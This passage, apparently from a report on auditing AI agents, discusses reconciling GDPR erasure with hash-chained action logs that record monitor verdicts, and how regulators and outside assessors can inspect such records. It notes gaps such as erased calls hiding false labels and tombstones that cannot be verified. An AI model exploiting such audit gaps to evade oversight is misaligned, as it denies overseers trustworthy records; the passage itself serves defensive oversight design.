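The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. If an append-only log contains a customer's email address, the log's operator may be legally required to delete it, even though deleting it breaks the hash chain.

The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that another law obliges a company to keep. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs might qualify, but it applies only where data protection law doesn't provide otherwise. This leaves some doubt about whether a company must erase data if a person asks within the six months. After that, the company needs another reason to keep the data.

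Operators can reduce the conflict by keeping personal data out of the log from the start. Suppose an agent emails a customer who later asks for erasure:

1. When the agent sends the email, the logging program encrypts the address and text with a new random key. It stores the encrypted data outside the log and the key somewhere else.
2. The log entry contains the hash of the encrypted data, the tool, the time and the monitor's verdict.
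3. When the customer asks for erasure, the operator destroys the key and every copy of it. It also deletes the encrypted data, unless they are on write-once storage.
4. The operator adds a new entry with the date of the erasure and the reason.

The original entry doesn't change, so all earlier roots and checkpoints remain valid.

Hashing the encrypted data is safer than hashing the address, because someone with a list of ten million addresses could hash them all in under a second on a modern graphics card and look for a match. Sharif's format has this weakness in its optional fingerprint, a plain hash of an action's full content that is meant to prove what the content was after it has been erased. If the content is a standard message in which only the address varies, an attacker can try every address on the list. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing, and destroying that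 number when the content is erased, would prevent this.

Sharif proposes replacing an erased record with a "tombstone" that preserves the chain. But in that format each record's hash covers the whole record, so a verifier can't recompute the old hash from the tombstone and has to accept the stored one. The verifier therefore can't tell from the hash alone whether a record was erased lawfully or because erasing it was convenient.

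It isn't settled that destroying an encryption key always counts as erasure under the GDPR, which doesn't define the term. The encrypted data might become readable if someone kept a copy of the key or broke the cipher years later. In draft guidelines from 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, generally treated encrypted and hashed personal data as still personal. The fields that stay in the log can also identify someone, for example if only one customer received an email in the recorded minute.

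A witness that holds only a log's roots is probably in a better position under data protection law than the operator. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of direct identifiers aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify the people concerned.

Erasure also limits what auditors can check. If the operator erases the contents of 400 of the day's 100,000 calls but keeps their labels, anyone can still compute the flag rate. However, a random sample of 3,000 calls will contain about 12 that graders cannot re-examine, and the auditor should report these as unresolved. An operator could also hide false labels by erasing the calls behind them, so the auditor should check that each erasure followed a real request or a fixed retention schedule.

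### Who may inspect the records

The 2026 amendment made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising AI in the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect a company remotely or on site, enter its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to keep all the data the office needs to assess compliance.

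The power to order a company to retain data matters because the office has five years to act on an infringement, while the company may delete its logs after six months. The order can't recover logs that the company has already deleted.

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but if it does, it risks a fine for incorrect or misleading information. Under a formal decision, it also risks a fine for incomplete information, so an investigator who worries about missing records should use one.

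Illinois's SB 315 provides for auditors to inspect AI developers' records from 2028. Until such laws take effect, outsiders mostly depend on what a company agrees to, as METR did in August 2026. OpenAI let in outside assessors in late 2026, but the scope of their work is disputed.

Companies have good reasons to limit such access. Agent transcripts can contain customers' private data, details of unreleased models and security weaknesses that an intruder could exploit, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. But when access is limited, the findings depend on which records and questions the company allows, as they did in METR's investigation.

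A contract can address part of this problem without giving assessors unlimited access. The company would first commit to a full list of its runs for the period, with a hash of each transcript. The assessors would then draw a random sample from it. The company could still withhold individual transcripts for stated reasons, but the assessors would know, and could publish, how many it had withheld. They would still need an independent record to check that the list was complete.
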